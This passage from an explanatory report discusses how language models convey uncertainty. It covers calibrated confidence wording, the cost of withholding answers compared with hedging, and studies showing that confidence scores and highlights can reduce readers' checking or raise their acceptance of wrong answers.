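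In tests with five models on three sets of questions, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% when the correction was fitted on the same kind of question, and by 30% to 62% when it was fitted on a different set. The method also did better than telling a model to hedge, or giving it the corrected confidence and letting it choose its own words.

The "readers" were three small language models, whose judgments the researchers compared with human judgments from an earlier study. The method also depends on how well it measures confidence. If the model gives the same wrong birth year all 20 times, it will probably state that year confidently. Because the method assigns one confidence level to a whole response, it would not show which part of Marchand's story was in doubt.

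Withholding every doubtful answer means withholding many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 71% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. If it gave the right answer higher confidence 85% of the time, it would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers.

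Hedged answers avoid this loss, as long as readers don't dismiss them. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. They suggest flagging only specific details, such as a date or a line of code. For Marchand, that would mean flagging his birth year and the inference about the prize, but stating the opening year plainly.

### How readers respond to warnings and highlights

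People can interpret an AI's confidence percentage in different ways. In the interviews by Warren and colleagues, some participants took it to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from its source. Someone who saw "60%" beside Marchand's biography could conclude that three of its five claims were true. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels had small effects on how people judged a chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right.

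Showing the uncertainty of each step can also discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each part of the argument, marks on uncertain words, or no uncertainty display. People who saw scores for each part followed the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate.

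The researchers suggest that people may have used the scores in place of outside evidence. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a related risk that if an answer marks only its uncertain parts, readers may assume someone has checked the rest. If an answer flags Marchand's birth year but states the prize claim plainly, the town may think the prize claim is safe.

Highlighting the facts behind an answer can mislead readers too. Nguyen and colleagues had models repeat each question with its key facts highlighted, and then highlight the same facts wherever the reasoning used them. They showed answers to arithmetic and reading questions to 63 students, some with the highlights and some without. Half of the answers were wrong, and the students had up to two minutes to judge each one:

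| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Highlights made the students faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. A highlight marks a fact used in the reasoning, but the reasoning can be faulty even when the fact is true. Someone who sees "1861" and "1889" highlighted in Marchand's biography may think the prize claim is supported, though neither year confirms the prize's rules.

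Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to help overall, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights increase the number of correct judgments only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, readers of 100 answers would reject about 14 right answers with highlights and 19 without, but they would accept 4.5 wrong answers with highlights and 2.8 without. These figures are rough, because results varied widely from student to student. Answers without highlights would be safer if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.
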